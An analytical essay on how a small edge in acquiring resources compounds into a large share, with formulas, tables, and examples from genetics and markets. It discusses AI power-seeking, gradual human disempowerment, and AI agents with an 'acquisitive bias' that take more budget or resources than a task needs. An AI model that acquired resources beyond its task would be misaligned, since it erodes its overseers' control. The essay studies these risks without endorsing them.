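# How long a small advantage in acquiring resources takes to become a large share: edge, cycle speed and horizon

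## The quantities involved: share, edge, cycle and horizon

Compounding is growth in which the gains from one round become part of the stake in the next. When two parties compound at slightly different rates, the gap between them widens every round, and if the difference persists, the faster party ends up with nearly all of their combined resources. This happens with family fortunes and firms over years or generations. The pattern has drawn new interest because of AI agents, which are software systems built on AI models that can plan, negotiate, trade and spend with little supervision. An agent that works quickly and without pause might complete many rounds in a short time. The time a small advantage takes to become a large share can be calculated once a few quantities are fixed, but fixing them is difficult.

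Two traders start with equal stakes and reinvest everything after each round. One grows 1% faster, meaning that the factor by which their holdings grow each round is 1.01 times the other's.

| Rounds completed | Faster trader's holdings, as a multiple of the slower trader's | Faster trader's share of the two combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 2.70 | 73.0% |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 99.995% |

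After ten rounds, an onlooker could easily attribute the gap to luck. After a hundred, it is nearly three to one, and after a thousand, the slower trader's share is negligible. The faster trader does the same thing in every round. The time this takes depends on the length of a round, since a thousand rounds last a millennium at one a year and about six weeks at one an hour. The example leaves out chance, the cost of each round, copying by the slower trader, taxes, inheritance and regulation.

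### Terms

The *share* of an agent (a person, a firm or an AI system) is the fraction it holds of some stated total. An agent that trades on someone's behalf usually earns for its owner, so a figure for an AI system's share has to specify whether it counts what the system owns or what it controls. These can differ. For example, a thousand small investors may own a fund in which a single system makes every decision.

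*Odds* are the share divided by one minus the share. A share of 50% is odds of 1, and the 73% in the table is odds of 2.7, which is also the ratio between the two traders. Odds are easier to work with than shares because a constant advantage multiplies the odds by the same factor every round, whereas the share changes slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in the middle.

The *edge*, written *e*, is the extra growth per round that an agent's holdings have over those of its rivals. In the example *e* is 0.01. If the slower trader gains 5% in a round, the faster one gains 6.05%, and for small numbers like these the edge is close to the difference in percentage points. *Log growth*, the natural logarithm of the factor by which holdings grow, is easier to work with because it adds up over rounds. An edge of 1% adds 0.00995 of log growth per round, so a hundred rounds add 0.995, and the exponential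 of 0.995 is the 2.70 in the table. The *net edge* is the edge left after the costs of running the round, such as fees, staff or computing.

An edge is a result, whereas an *acquisitive bias* is a tendency to choose, keep or bargain for resources slightly more than the task or the rivals' behaviour would imply. An agent with this bias may gain nothing from it, for instance because it haggles so hard that it loses deals, and an agent without it may still have an edge because its costs are lower.

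A *cycle* is one round of committing resources, getting the result back and committing them again. Recommitting the resources matters as much as the gain. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a town of 100 AI agents and gave 20 of them, chosen at random, a windfall of 5,000 Nepalese rupees. About 13 simulated days later, those agents still had 96.7% of it. Because they held the money instead of putting it through further cycles, the windfall did not compound.

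The *cycle rate*, *f*, is the number of cycles completed per year. The *horizon*, *H*, is how long gains compound before a payout, a retirement or a *reset* (any event that returns holdings to or near their starting level). *Time to concentration* is the calendar time an edge takes to raise a starting share to a stated threshold. It equals the number of cycles required divided by *f*. If it is longer than *H*, the share does not reach the threshold.

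### A share of what?

Whether a share is large depends on the total it is measured against and the threshold chosen. An agent with $1 million holds 10% of a market in which $10 million is at work. Assuming a round $500 trillion for all the world's capital, the same agent holds two billionths of it. With an edge of 1% per cycle, the agent needs about 221 cycles to go from 10% to 50% of the small market, and about 2,000 to reach half of the world's capital. The second figure also assumes that an edge earned in one niche would survive in every other line of business, which there is little reason to expect. Claims about concentration often switch from one total to another, which can remove most of their plausibility.

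Growth in the total is separate from growth in share. If an economy grows from 100 units to 300 while one group's holdings grow from 10 to 120, the group's share rises from 10% to 40%. Everyone else goes from 90 units to 180, so their holdings double even though their share falls from 90% to 60%. If all holdings triple together, every agent becomes three times as rich, but no share changes. The edge measures only the difference in growth between agents, so any growth they have in common cancels out.

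### Why the question arises for AI agents

Much of the interest in this subject goes back to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known statement. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a dissertation that quotes him, gives an example from Atari games in which staying alive helps a program whether it is trying to finish the game or satisfy its curiosity. Money and energy would be similarly useful outside games. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls its version the resource constraint thesis, and its clearest example is computing power, which an AI system needs in order to run at all.

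Arbel and his co-authors also describe a route that does not depend on any one agent's inclinations. They propose a legal form of company that humans own and AI systems run. These companies would compete for funds and computing power. Badly organised ones would squander what they had and drop out, and the survivors would be those whose internal controls kept their resources directed at a consistent goal. This selection could leave a population of careful accumulators even if few of the original companies accumulated carefully.

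Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the thesis and finds "at least an element of truth" in it. He doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they confer without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, but this helps little with the present question, since an agent starting with a tiny share has no such chance. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further, arguing that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in a form strong enough to support the conclusion that AI agents will seek power and disempower humanity in the process.

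Compounding requires much less than the claim Thorstad criticises. A mild pull towards resources, present in many agents but too weak to notice in any of them, would be enough to start it, provided the pull brings in actual gains. Thorstad's criticism leaves this weaker claim mostly intact. But instrumental convergence gives at most the direction of the pull. It doesn't distinguish a 1% edge from a 0.001% edge or from none, and the time to concentration is very sensitive to the size of the edge. Estimating that size requires evidence about what agents do.

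*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument that does not depend on acquisitive agents. It argues that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden seizure or coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. In its account, the economy, culture and the state serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, for example through voting and consumer choice, and partly because they cannot function without people. The paper notes that labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI systems come to do the work more cheaply, money stops flowing mainly to workers, who then lose much of their power as consumers. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose ground to firms that do not. Economic power then brings political and cultural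 power, which helps to remove the remaining obstacles to this shift.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay well off while their role in economic decisions shrinks, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The earlier example of the tripling economy is a case of relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment becomes possible when the total supply of a resource, such as land, cannot grow to make up for a lost share, or when AI systems outbid people for energy and raw materials.

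The step about supervision is an edge in the sense defined above, because one group of firms grows faster than another, round after round. But compounding does not fully describe the process. When a company hands its purchasing or investment decisions to AI systems, capital under AI control rises overnight although nobody's holdings have grown. Such handovers could change a group's share much faster than any plausible edge, and could also be reversed faster. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the process directly by measuring AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the scale of AI spending that no human supervises. They describe the direction of the process and the pressures behind it, but do not estimate its rate. Their only trajectory comes from a simplified model in which the fraction of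 tasks left to people falls to zero over a fixed time chosen by the modeller.

According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, explicitly or implicitly, that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. In the terms used here, they assume a very long horizon.

### The claimed loop between wealth and capability

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 describe a mechanism that would make the edge itself grow. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a feedback loop in which economic advantage buys more capable agents, which then extract further gains for their owners. They expect the speed at which agents can deal with one another to make the loop worse, and they coin the term "high-frequency negotiation" by analogy with high-frequency trading. *Risks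 and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), calls this a "capability-wealth feedback loop" and adds that reputation could compound in a similar way, because agents in good standing attract more business, which improves their standing whatever the quality of their work.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Reid and colleagues take the loop from Tomašev and colleagues, and both rely on one experimental result, by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, that more capable agents get better terms when they negotiate with other agents. That result supports half of the loop. The other half, in which the winnings buy enough additional capability to widen the gap, is an extrapolation. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents capturing the infrastructure they work on at scale.

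The feedback loop in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) runs through capital markets. Investors find that they get the best returns by pooling capital and delegating its use to a few human or AI agents, which draws in more capital. The paper acknowledges that it has historically been unclear whether large pools outperform small ones, but argues that AI will give large pools the advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which higher output pays for more chips and yields more data, both of which improve AI capabilities and so raise output again. The paper considers this loop already under way within single firms. In its model, the condition for the loop to sustain an acceleration by itself is much more complicated than the condition for feedback through better algorithms alone.

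The loop may also stall. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) accept that firms with more data could build better agents, attract more users and so gather more data. But they write that capable agents could instead become cheap and widely available, letting small entrants do what used to take a large staff. If rivals can rent the same agent at the same price, wealth no longer buys an edge. The paper also reports that adding more agents of the same kind brings sharply diminishing returns.

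A lead builds faster if the edge grows with it. With a constant edge of 1%, the lead of one trader over another doubles about every 70 cycles, so a sixteenfold lead takes about 279. If the edge doubled each time the lead doubled, a sixteenfold lead would take about 131 cycles, with most of the gain in the last few dozen. This doubling rule is invented for illustration. None of the five papers gives the loop's gain per turn or the length of a turn.

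The only time scale measured in an agent economy is for wealth becoming slightly more equal. In the simulated town, Regmi and colleagues found that inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient (which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1), fell from 0.674 to about 0.64 by the tenth week and then levelled off, with no sign of wealth concentrating. The ranking of agents by wealth hardly changed over two simulated weeks, when the rank correlation between starting and final wealth was 0.964, but the correlation fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26. The evidence is thin because there were only five long runs, just one of them 26 weeks, and agents that hardly spend or reinvest are a poor test of compounding. It does show that a short observation can mislead about where a distribution is heading.

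### Four inputs

Once the total and the threshold are set, the simplest case depends on four numbers: the starting share, the edge, the cycle rate and the horizon. The starting share determines how much the odds must grow, and the edge determines how much they grow in each cycle. The cycle rate converts the number of cycles into calendar time. Edge and cycle rate can substitute for each other, since a 1% edge used 100 times a year and a 0.01% edge used 10,000 times a year both multiply a lead by about 2.7 annually. An edge too small to notice in any single deal can therefore matter a lot, if it remains after the costs of dealing that often.

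A small edge may not produce a large share before the horizon. At one cycle a year, a 1% edge needs about 221 years to turn a tenth of a market into half of it. If a reset comes after 80 years, the share will have reached only about 20%.

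## How many cycles an edge needs to produce a large share

Suppose an agent holds an amount *A* of some resource and all its rivals together hold *B*, so that its odds are *A* divided by *B*. In one cycle the rivals' holdings grow by a factor of 1 + *g*, where *g* is the growth that everyone in the market has in common. The agent's holdings grow by a factor of (1 + *g*)(1 + *e*). Its odds after the cycle are

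*A*(1 + *g*)(1 + *e*) ÷ *B*(1 + *g*) = (*A* ÷ *B*)(1 + *e*)

The common growth cancels, so one cycle multiplies the odds by 1 + *e*, and *N* cycles multiply them by 1 + *e* raised to the power *N*. The number of cycles between any two shares is therefore

*N* = ln(target odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ ln(1 + *e*)

The numerator of this fraction is the required log growth in the odds, and the denominator is the log growth per cycle. The share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

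An agent with 0.01% of a market has odds of 1 to 9,999. To reach a share of one half, or odds of 1 to 1, its odds have to grow 9,999-fold, which is a log growth of 9.21. An edge of 1% adds 0.00995 to the log odds per cycle, so the agent needs about 926 cycles. It needs about 9,215 cycles with an edge of 0.1% and about 92,100 with an edge of 0.01%. For a small edge *e*, ln(1 + *e*) is almost equal to *e*, so the number of cycles is roughly proportional to 1/*e*.

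Because *g* cancels, it makes no difference whether the market is booming or shrinking, or whether *g* changes from one cycle to the next. If a bad cycle cuts the rivals' holdings to 80% of what they were and the agent's to 80.8%, the agent has gained as much ground as it would have in a boom. The edge can vary too, since log growth adds up. An edge that alternates between 2% and nothing takes the agent from 0.01% to 50% in about 930 cycles, against 926 for a steady 1%. (Random variation in results is a harder matter, which a later section takes up.)

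The next table gives the cycles needed at an edge of 1%. For an edge of 0.1%, multiply by about ten.

| Starting share | Cycles to reach 10% | Cycles to reach 50% | Cycles to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 241 | 462 | 683 |
| 0.01% | 705 | 926 | 1,146 |
| 0.0001% | 1,168 | 1,388 | 1,609 |

The starting share affects the number of cycles only through a logarithm, so it matters much less than the edge. An agent that starts with 0.0001% of the market needs only about 50% more cycles to reach half the market than one that starts with 0.01%, whereas an edge a hundred times smaller makes the wait about a hundred times longer. An estimate of the time to concentration is therefore about as good as the estimate of the edge, and a rough figure for the starting share is usually enough.

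The formula treats all rivals as one block, which can mislead. Suppose the agent with 0.01% has an edge of 1% over most of the market, but a group that starts with 1% of the market has an edge of 0.8% over the same competitors. Both outgrow the rest of the market, but the agent starts a hundred times smaller than the group and gains on it by only about 0.2% per cycle, so it takes about 2,320 cycles to reach half the market instead of 926. In the long run, the agent's share depends on its edge over the fastest-growing rival. If another agent has the same edge, the two eventually divide the market in the proportions in which they started.

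### Why the share looks negligible for most of the time

With a starting share of 0.01% and an edge of 1%, the agent's share develops as follows.

| Cycles completed | Share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 200 | 0.07% |
| 400 | 0.5% |
| 600 | 3.8% |
| 700 | 9.6% |
| 800 | 22% |
| 900 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 1,200 | 94% |

The agent gains fewer than ten percentage points in the first 700 cycles and 58 in the next 300. Plotted against time, its share follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at first, then steep, then almost flat again near the top. In any one cycle the share rises by roughly *e* × share × (1 − share), where *e* is the edge and 1 − share is what the agent's rivals hold. This comes to 0.25 percentage points per cycle at a share of 50%, which is 2,500 times the 0.0001 points at a share of 0.01%.

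Barton's (2016) lecture notes on population genetics give a rule of thumb for the two phases. Something rare with a small advantage takes about ln(1 ÷ starting share) ÷ *e* cycles to become noticeable, then spends a much shorter time, on the order of 1/*e* cycles, at intermediate shares. In his example, which starts at one in 100,000 with a 1% advantage, it takes roughly 930 generations to reach 10% and about 440 more to reach 90%.

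Extrapolating from recent gains in share therefore gives a badly wrong forecast. At cycle 400 in the table, the agent has about half a percent of the market, having gained a third of a point in the last hundred cycles. At that pace it would need nearly 15,000 more cycles to reach half the market, but it gets there in 526 more. The odds are a better guide because they rise in a straight line on a logarithmic scale from the start, so two early readings are enough to fix the slope. This method works only if the edge is steady and large enough to stand out from chance, and few people would be measuring such small shares.

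### Gains that are spent or paid out

All of this assumes that the agent reinvests its extra gain. Suppose the same agent sets aside its 1% gain each cycle while its rivals' holdings stay constant. After 926 cycles it has collected 9.26 times its original stake, whereas with reinvestment it would hold about 10,000 times that stake. If it keeps the gains as idle cash, its share has risen from 0.01% to about 0.1%, and it would need about a million cycles to match its rivals' combined holdings. If it spends the gains, or its owner withdraws them, its share stays at 0.01%.

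In a growing market, an agent that pays out all its earnings loses share, even if it earns more than its rivals. Suppose the rivals earn 5% per cycle and reinvest it, while the agent earns 6.05% and pays out all of it. The common growth no longer cancels, because only the rivals are compounding, and the agent's odds halve about every 14 cycles.

In most real cases, between the extremes, part of the gain is consumed and part is reinvested. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) examines whether markets move wealth towards traders with accurate beliefs. In its main example, one of two events happens each period. Every trader consumes the same fixed fraction of its wealth and stakes the rest on the two events in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. Each period, the ratio of any two traders' wealth changes by a factor that depends only on the probability each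 had given to the event that happened. The fraction reinvested cancels, just as *g* does, because it is the same for every trader.

When traders reinvest different fractions of their wealth, the difference becomes part of the edge. A trader that reinvests 99% of its wealth each period has an edge of about 1% over an equally accurate one that reinvests 98%. In Blume and Easley's more general model, each trader has a survival index, which is the logarithm of its patience (how heavily it weighs future consumption against present consumption) minus a measure of how far its beliefs are from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest one eventually loses everything. Reinvesting 98% instead of 99% lowers the index by about as much as believing that a fair coin lands heads 57% of the time. An agent with an excellent strategy can therefore lose to a mediocre one if its owner spends freely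 and the mediocre agent's owner spends nothing.

### The same equation for genes and technologies

Biologists worked out this equation, with generations in place of cycles, long before anyone applied it to AI agents. *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a chapter of an online genetics textbook from LibreTexts, derives it for two variants of a gene in an organism with a single copy of each gene. Each generation multiplies a variant's numbers by its *fitness*, the average number of offspring its carriers leave. The change in the variants' shares depends only on the ratio of their fitnesses, so any factor common to both cancels. The number of generations is the log of the ratio of final to starting odds, divided by the log of the ratio of the fitnesses.

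In one of the chapter's examples, a mutant virus's odds rise while the total amount of virus collapses. Researchers infected a macaque with a relative of HIV and began drug treatment after 12 weeks. The amount of virus in its blood fell at first, because the drug stopped the original strain from replicating, but a resistant mutant then arose and spread. The mutant was undetectable in week 13, made up about 65% of the virus by week 16 and had taken over completely by week 20. Under the textbook's assumptions of one generation a day and a single mutant among 150,000 viruses when treatment began, the formula gives the mutant an edge of about 56% per generation, which is enough to go from less than a thousandth of a percent of the virus to a majority in four weeks.

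The first full treatment was Haldane's *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection* (1924), which aimed to show that natural selection could work fast enough to account for the evolution that had taken place. Haldane calculated that if two types do not interbreed and 999 of one survive for every 1,000 of the other, the favoured type needs 9,184 generations to go from 1% to 99%. The formula above agrees to within two generations. He also described the S-shaped path and noted that the time needed varies inversely with the size of the advantage.

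Haldane then worked backwards from an observed takeover to the advantage behind it. The dark form of the peppered moth first appeared in Manchester in 1848 and had displaced the pale form there by 1901. To rise from at most 1% to at least 99% in 50 years, at one generation a year, dark moths must have survived at a rate at least 50% higher than pale ones. The simple formula gives an edge of only 20%. Haldane's figure is higher because moths inherit two copies of each gene, and a dark moth can carry a hidden copy of the pale gene, which selection cannot act on. For the same reason, an advantage of one in a thousand takes 16,582 generations instead of 9,184. An agent whose edge applies to only part of what it holds would be slowed similarly.

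The equation also fits the replacement of old products by new ones. Peterka's *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (1977) set out to explain why an earlier model by Fisher and Pry had worked so well. Fisher and Pry had collected 17 substitutions, such as synthetic for natural rubber and detergent for soap, and found that the new product's odds followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They put the "takeover time", from 10% of the market to 90%, at 58 years for synthetic rubber and 10.5 years for the basic oxygen furnace, which replaced the open hearth in steelmaking. The odds grow 81-fold during each takeover, so the implied edges are about 8% and 52% a year.

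In his explanation, Peterka assumed that an established technology has to grow out of its own earnings, with no net inflow of outside capital, and showed that the market price then drops out of the equations for market shares. The shares still depend on differences in production costs, on how much investment each technology needs and on how fast the total market grows, so growth in the total does not always cancel as *g* does above. The largest departures from the curve came from synthetic rubber, which governments had promoted heavily during the Second World War, as one would expect when money comes from outside the cycle.

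The fit is impressive, but the model would probably fit a random sample less well. Fisher and Pry studied substitutions that were already well under way, so they would have missed new products that gained a few percent of a market and stalled. The entry for plastic replacing metal in cars was partly a forecast. It put the halfway point at 1981, four years after Peterka's report, but cars are still mostly metal by weight, so an edge that is steady in the early data may not last.

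Blume and Easley warn against taking the biological comparison too far. They use words like "fitness" for convenience, but they see no clear counterpart in markets to the way parents pass genes to offspring. An important difference here is that a trader can copy a better strategy, whereas a moth cannot copy a better-adapted neighbour's genes. Blume and Easley leave copying out of their model, which they suggest is reasonable when people trade much faster than they learn from one another. This may be true of a well-developed financial market, where shifts in wealth would then matter more than copying. In a slow market, such as housing in a small town, people may learn from one another faster than they trade.

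### When the edge changes with size

So far the agent's edge has been the same at every size. There are reasons to expect otherwise, and they point in both directions.

An edge can grow with wealth partly because larger sums justify more effort to invest well. In *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Best and Dogra (2023) start from the point that finding better investments takes about as much effort whatever the sum invested. If managing money full time adds five percentage points to the annual return, it is worth $50 million a year to someone with $1 billion and $500 to someone with $10,000, who would earn more from a job. In their model, people differ only in their starting wealth and there is no randomness, yet the rich manage their money more carefully, earn higher returns and save more, until a small minority owns all the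 capital and everyone else works for wages.

The evidence on real returns is mixed. Best and Dogra cite Norwegian data in which richer households earn higher returns even within the same class of asset, which fits their account. They also cite Swedish data in which most of the difference in returns is a reward for taking more risk.

Best and Dogra's most surprising result is that, in their model, cheap financial services such as index funds and automated advisers lead to fewer and larger fortunes. For a single household taken alone, these services narrow the gap in returns and so reduce inequality. But when management adds less to returns, a person must be richer before managing full time is worthwhile. If existing managers respond by running down their wealth, capital becomes scarcer and its return rises, until some people again find it worth accumulating enough to manage full time. The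 result describes where the economy settles, and Best and Dogra don't estimate how long it takes to get there. It does complicate the hope that cheap AI agents, available to everyone, would by themselves keep wealth spread out.

An edge can also shrink with size. A trader with $10,000 can buy at the quoted price, while one with a billion dollars pushes the price up by buying. The best opportunities in a niche are limited, so a large agent has to put the rest of its money into worse ones.

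If partners meet at random, a group that profits by getting better terms from others keeps a constant edge as it grows. It earns less per unit of its own holdings because more of its deals are internal, but its remaining rivals lose more per unit of theirs because more of their deals are with the group, and the two effects balance. The edge does fall when the hard bargainers deal mostly with each other. Haldane worked through an equivalent case with litters of embryos competing for space in the womb. Suppose there are three litters of 20, one all strong, one all weak and one evenly mixed, with room for 10 survivors in each. If strong embryos survive 1.5 times as often as weak ones when they compete, 16 strong and 14 weak survive. Open competition among all the embryos would have left 18 strong and 12 weak. The difference arises because the advantage has no effect in the two uniform litters.

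An agent that starts with a 0.01% share has to grow its odds tenfold four times to reach 50%. The table shows how many cycles this takes, rounded to whole cycles, if its edge starts at 0.1% and then stays constant, doubles after each tenfold step, or halves after each one.

| Tenfold step in the odds | Constant edge | Edge doubles at each step | Edge halves at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (share reaches about 0.1%) | 2,304 | 2,304 | 2,304 |
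| Second (about 1%) | 2,304 | 1,152 | 4,606 |
| Third (about 9%) | 2,304 | 577 | 9,211 |
| Fourth (50%) | 2,304 | 289 | 18,422 |
| Total | 9,215 | 4,322 | 34,543 |

In both of the last two columns, most of the cycles pass while the edge is smallest. When the edge doubles at each step, more than half of the cycles pass before the share reaches 0.1%. By the last step the edge is eight times what it was at the start, but the whole process still takes almost half as long as it would with a constant edge. The feedback loop between wealth and capability described in the previous section would therefore shorten the wait much less than its final speed suggests, unless it was already strong when the agent was small. When the edge halves at each step, growing from 9% to 50% takes longer than everything before it. An agent whose edge shrinks like this might look like a future monopolist at 5% and never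 become one, because something would probably interrupt its growth first.

### Accelerating growth and a head start

In the doubling case, each step takes about half as long as the one before. Ten more tenfold steps would add only about 300 cycles to the 4,322. Growth that speeds up with size in this way is *superexponential*. With such growth, a head start is enough to widen the gap, even without a better method.

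Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies this to national economies. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the analysis as speculative. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, neither has an edge and the ratio between them never changes. But if AI and robots came to do most mental and physical work, an economy could invest its output in more of them, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as it grew. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth by much.

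In the model, each economy's size at time *t* is *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its starting size and *k* is a constant that is the same for all economies. An economy's growth rate is therefore *k* times its current size, so a country that is 50% larger than another also grows 50% faster. The edge is the difference between the two growth rates, and it widens as the gap in size does. If the leader starts 50% larger, then when it has grown tenfold, the other has grown only 2.5-fold, and the leader's share of their combined size has risen from 60% to 86%. When the leader has grown a hundredfold, the other has not quite tripled, and the leader's share is 98%.

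Forethought also explains the effect in terms of time. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a country with a 50% lead is 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same growth path, the gap stays at 14 years. But once economies double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large.

Trade is the first difficulty, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

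Forethought thinks a leader in AI might reach a large share of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, a share of about 72%. Britain's rise was slow, though, with an average edge of just over half a percent a year over 400 years.

No country makes everything it needs. Rebuilding the supply chain for computer chips alone would be very expensive, so a sudden break in trade would hurt the leader too. Forethought thinks a determined leader could bear this harm, since a fast-growing economy would soon recover, but considers a gradual separation more likely.

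The objection Forethought takes most seriously is technological diffusion. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leading country has to invent, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century. Copying is hard to stop. Forethought gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, whose announcement gave competitors enough of a hint to build similar systems.

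Ordinary commerce would spread the technology further. If American companies led in AI and competed with one another for customers, they would sell their AI abroad, where much of the world's machinery and skilled labour is. German manufacturers, for example, would use it to build robots in their own factories. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own companies richer. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, and it is unsure whether any country would make one. It thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies, extending the existing export controls on chips, is the most likely to try.

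Suppose an agent starts at 0.01% with an edge of 1%, and in every cycle its rivals copy enough to remove 1% of whatever edge remains. By the formula, the agent's odds grow by a factor of only about 2.7 in total, however long it continues, and its share settles at about 0.027%. For it ever to reach half the market, the edge would need a half-life of at least about 640 cycles. The outcome depends on the speed of copying relative to the length of a cycle, so an agent with short cycles could get much further before its rivals caught up. Accelerating growth could help the agent, but rivals with capable AI could presumably copy faster as well.

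Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. A company can coordinate better than a country and has less reason to make sales that help its competitors. It would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI, and would then have to build up more physical capital than everyone else before the monopoly ended. In Forethought's illustration, the company acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Its machinery would have to double every month, since nine doublings of $1 trillion make $512 trillion. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AI can do all human work. At that rate, the company would own less than half a percent of the total after nine months. An addition to the piece argues that the nine months should be counted from a later point, when AI systems have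 already improved much further and could design faster-growing machinery. Forethought now considers the scenario more plausible than it first did, though still unlikely.

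## From a tendency to acquire to a measurable edge

The cycle counts above assume a given edge. An acquisitive bias can produce one if, compared with its rivals, the agent keeps more of what it earns, gets better terms in its deals, or more often chooses the option that brings in resources. A short formula converts each of these into *e*, but it also needs a second number, such as the return on capital or the volume of trade. Whether the bias matters often depends on that number.

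### Three conversions

Suppose every agent earns a return *r* on its holdings in each cycle, reinvests a fraction *s* of that return and consumes the rest. Its holdings grow by a factor of 1 + *rs*. If one agent saves a fraction *s*₁ and its rivals save *s*₀, dividing the first growth factor by the second gives

*e* = *r*(*s*₁ − *s*₀) ÷ (1 + *rs*₀)

The denominator is close to 1 when returns are small, so the edge is roughly the return times the extra fraction saved. With a return of 5% a cycle, an agent that saves 82% among rivals that save 80% has an edge of about 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. This kind of edge is limited because the fraction saved can't exceed 100%. Against the same rivals, an agent that consumes nothing has an edge of about 1%. If the return is zero, there is no edge, which is why the agents in Regmi and colleagues' simulated town gained nothing from thrift.

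The edge from better prices depends on how much an agent trades. If its prices are better than its rivals' by a fraction *p*, and in each cycle it trades goods worth *v* for every unit of capital it holds, then *e* is about *p* × *v*. A wholesaler with $1 million of capital that buys and sells $2 million of goods in a cycle needs prices only 0.05% better to have an edge of 0.1%. A household with $500,000 that bargains over $10,000 of purchases a year needs a 5% discount for the same edge, and it has to save the discount instead of spending it.

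Many decisions include an option that brings in more resources than the alternative, such as asking for a larger budget than the job requires. If an agent takes such an option 52% of the time, its rivals take it 50% of the time, and each use adds 5% to the agent's holdings, the agent's edge is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1% per cycle. Over 1,000 cycles, the agent takes the option about 20 more times than a rival does. Those 20 extra gains of 5% multiply its holdings by 2.65 relative to the rival's, close to the 2.72 that a steady 0.1% edge would give. This calculation assumes that the 5% is a fraction of the agent's total holdings. If the option instead adds 5% to a fee worth a hundredth of those holdings, the edge falls to 0.001%.

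The three agents would look rather different to an observer. One is slightly frugal, one is slightly better at haggling, and one leans slightly in decisions that are otherwise balanced. But each would need about 9,200 cycles to go from 0.01% of a market to half of it. The edges add up, so an agent with all three biases would need about 3,100.

The gains also have to be net of any losses the behaviour causes. Suppose a seller normally makes 10% on each sale and starts holding out for 12%. If this drives away more than one buyer in six, the seller makes less than before, and its acquisitive bias has given it a negative edge.

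### Saving and the most patient owner

The theory behind the saving case goes back to 1928, when the mathematician Frank Ramsey closed a paper on how much a nation should save with a prediction. In the long run, he thought, society would divide into the thrifty, who would have all they could want, and the improvident, who would live at subsistence. Patient people keep accumulating capital as long as its return is more than they require for waiting, and their accumulation pushes the return down. Once the return falls below what less patient people require, those people start to spend their capital, and the patient end up owning all of it. Blume and Easley's survival index, which ranks traders partly by patience, rests on the same idea.

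Wages counteract this because an owner's share depends on what everyone else adds to the capital stock, and most people add to it out of wages. If capital earns 30% of national income and returns 5% a year, wages come to about 11.7% of the value of the capital stock each year, and workers who save a tenth of their wages add about 1.2% to it. That is about twelve times the slightly frugal owner's 0.1% edge, so that owner's share would shrink even though they save more than other owners.

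In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel argue that AI could remove this check. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument, in a 2013 book, that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them. As the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and the workers who used it became more valuable. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy.

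Full automation here means that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. A shortage of workers then no longer limits what extra machines can produce, so the return on capital stops falling as capital accumulates. Nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

Trammell and Patel then argue that inequality among those owners would settle at a very high level and stay there if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, saved the same fraction and earned the same return. In the terms used here, nobody would have an edge. They expect inequality to keep rising, however, because some owners will save more than others and because large investors can buy into private firms that are closed to small ones. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel expect differences in investing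 skill to fade, since people with the same budget could buy the same AI advice, but differences in thrift to remain. They also expect people to look for ways to bind their heirs, because family fortunes have often ended when somebody spent them. They note that it may be much easier to commit an AI agent to a fixed policy than a person.

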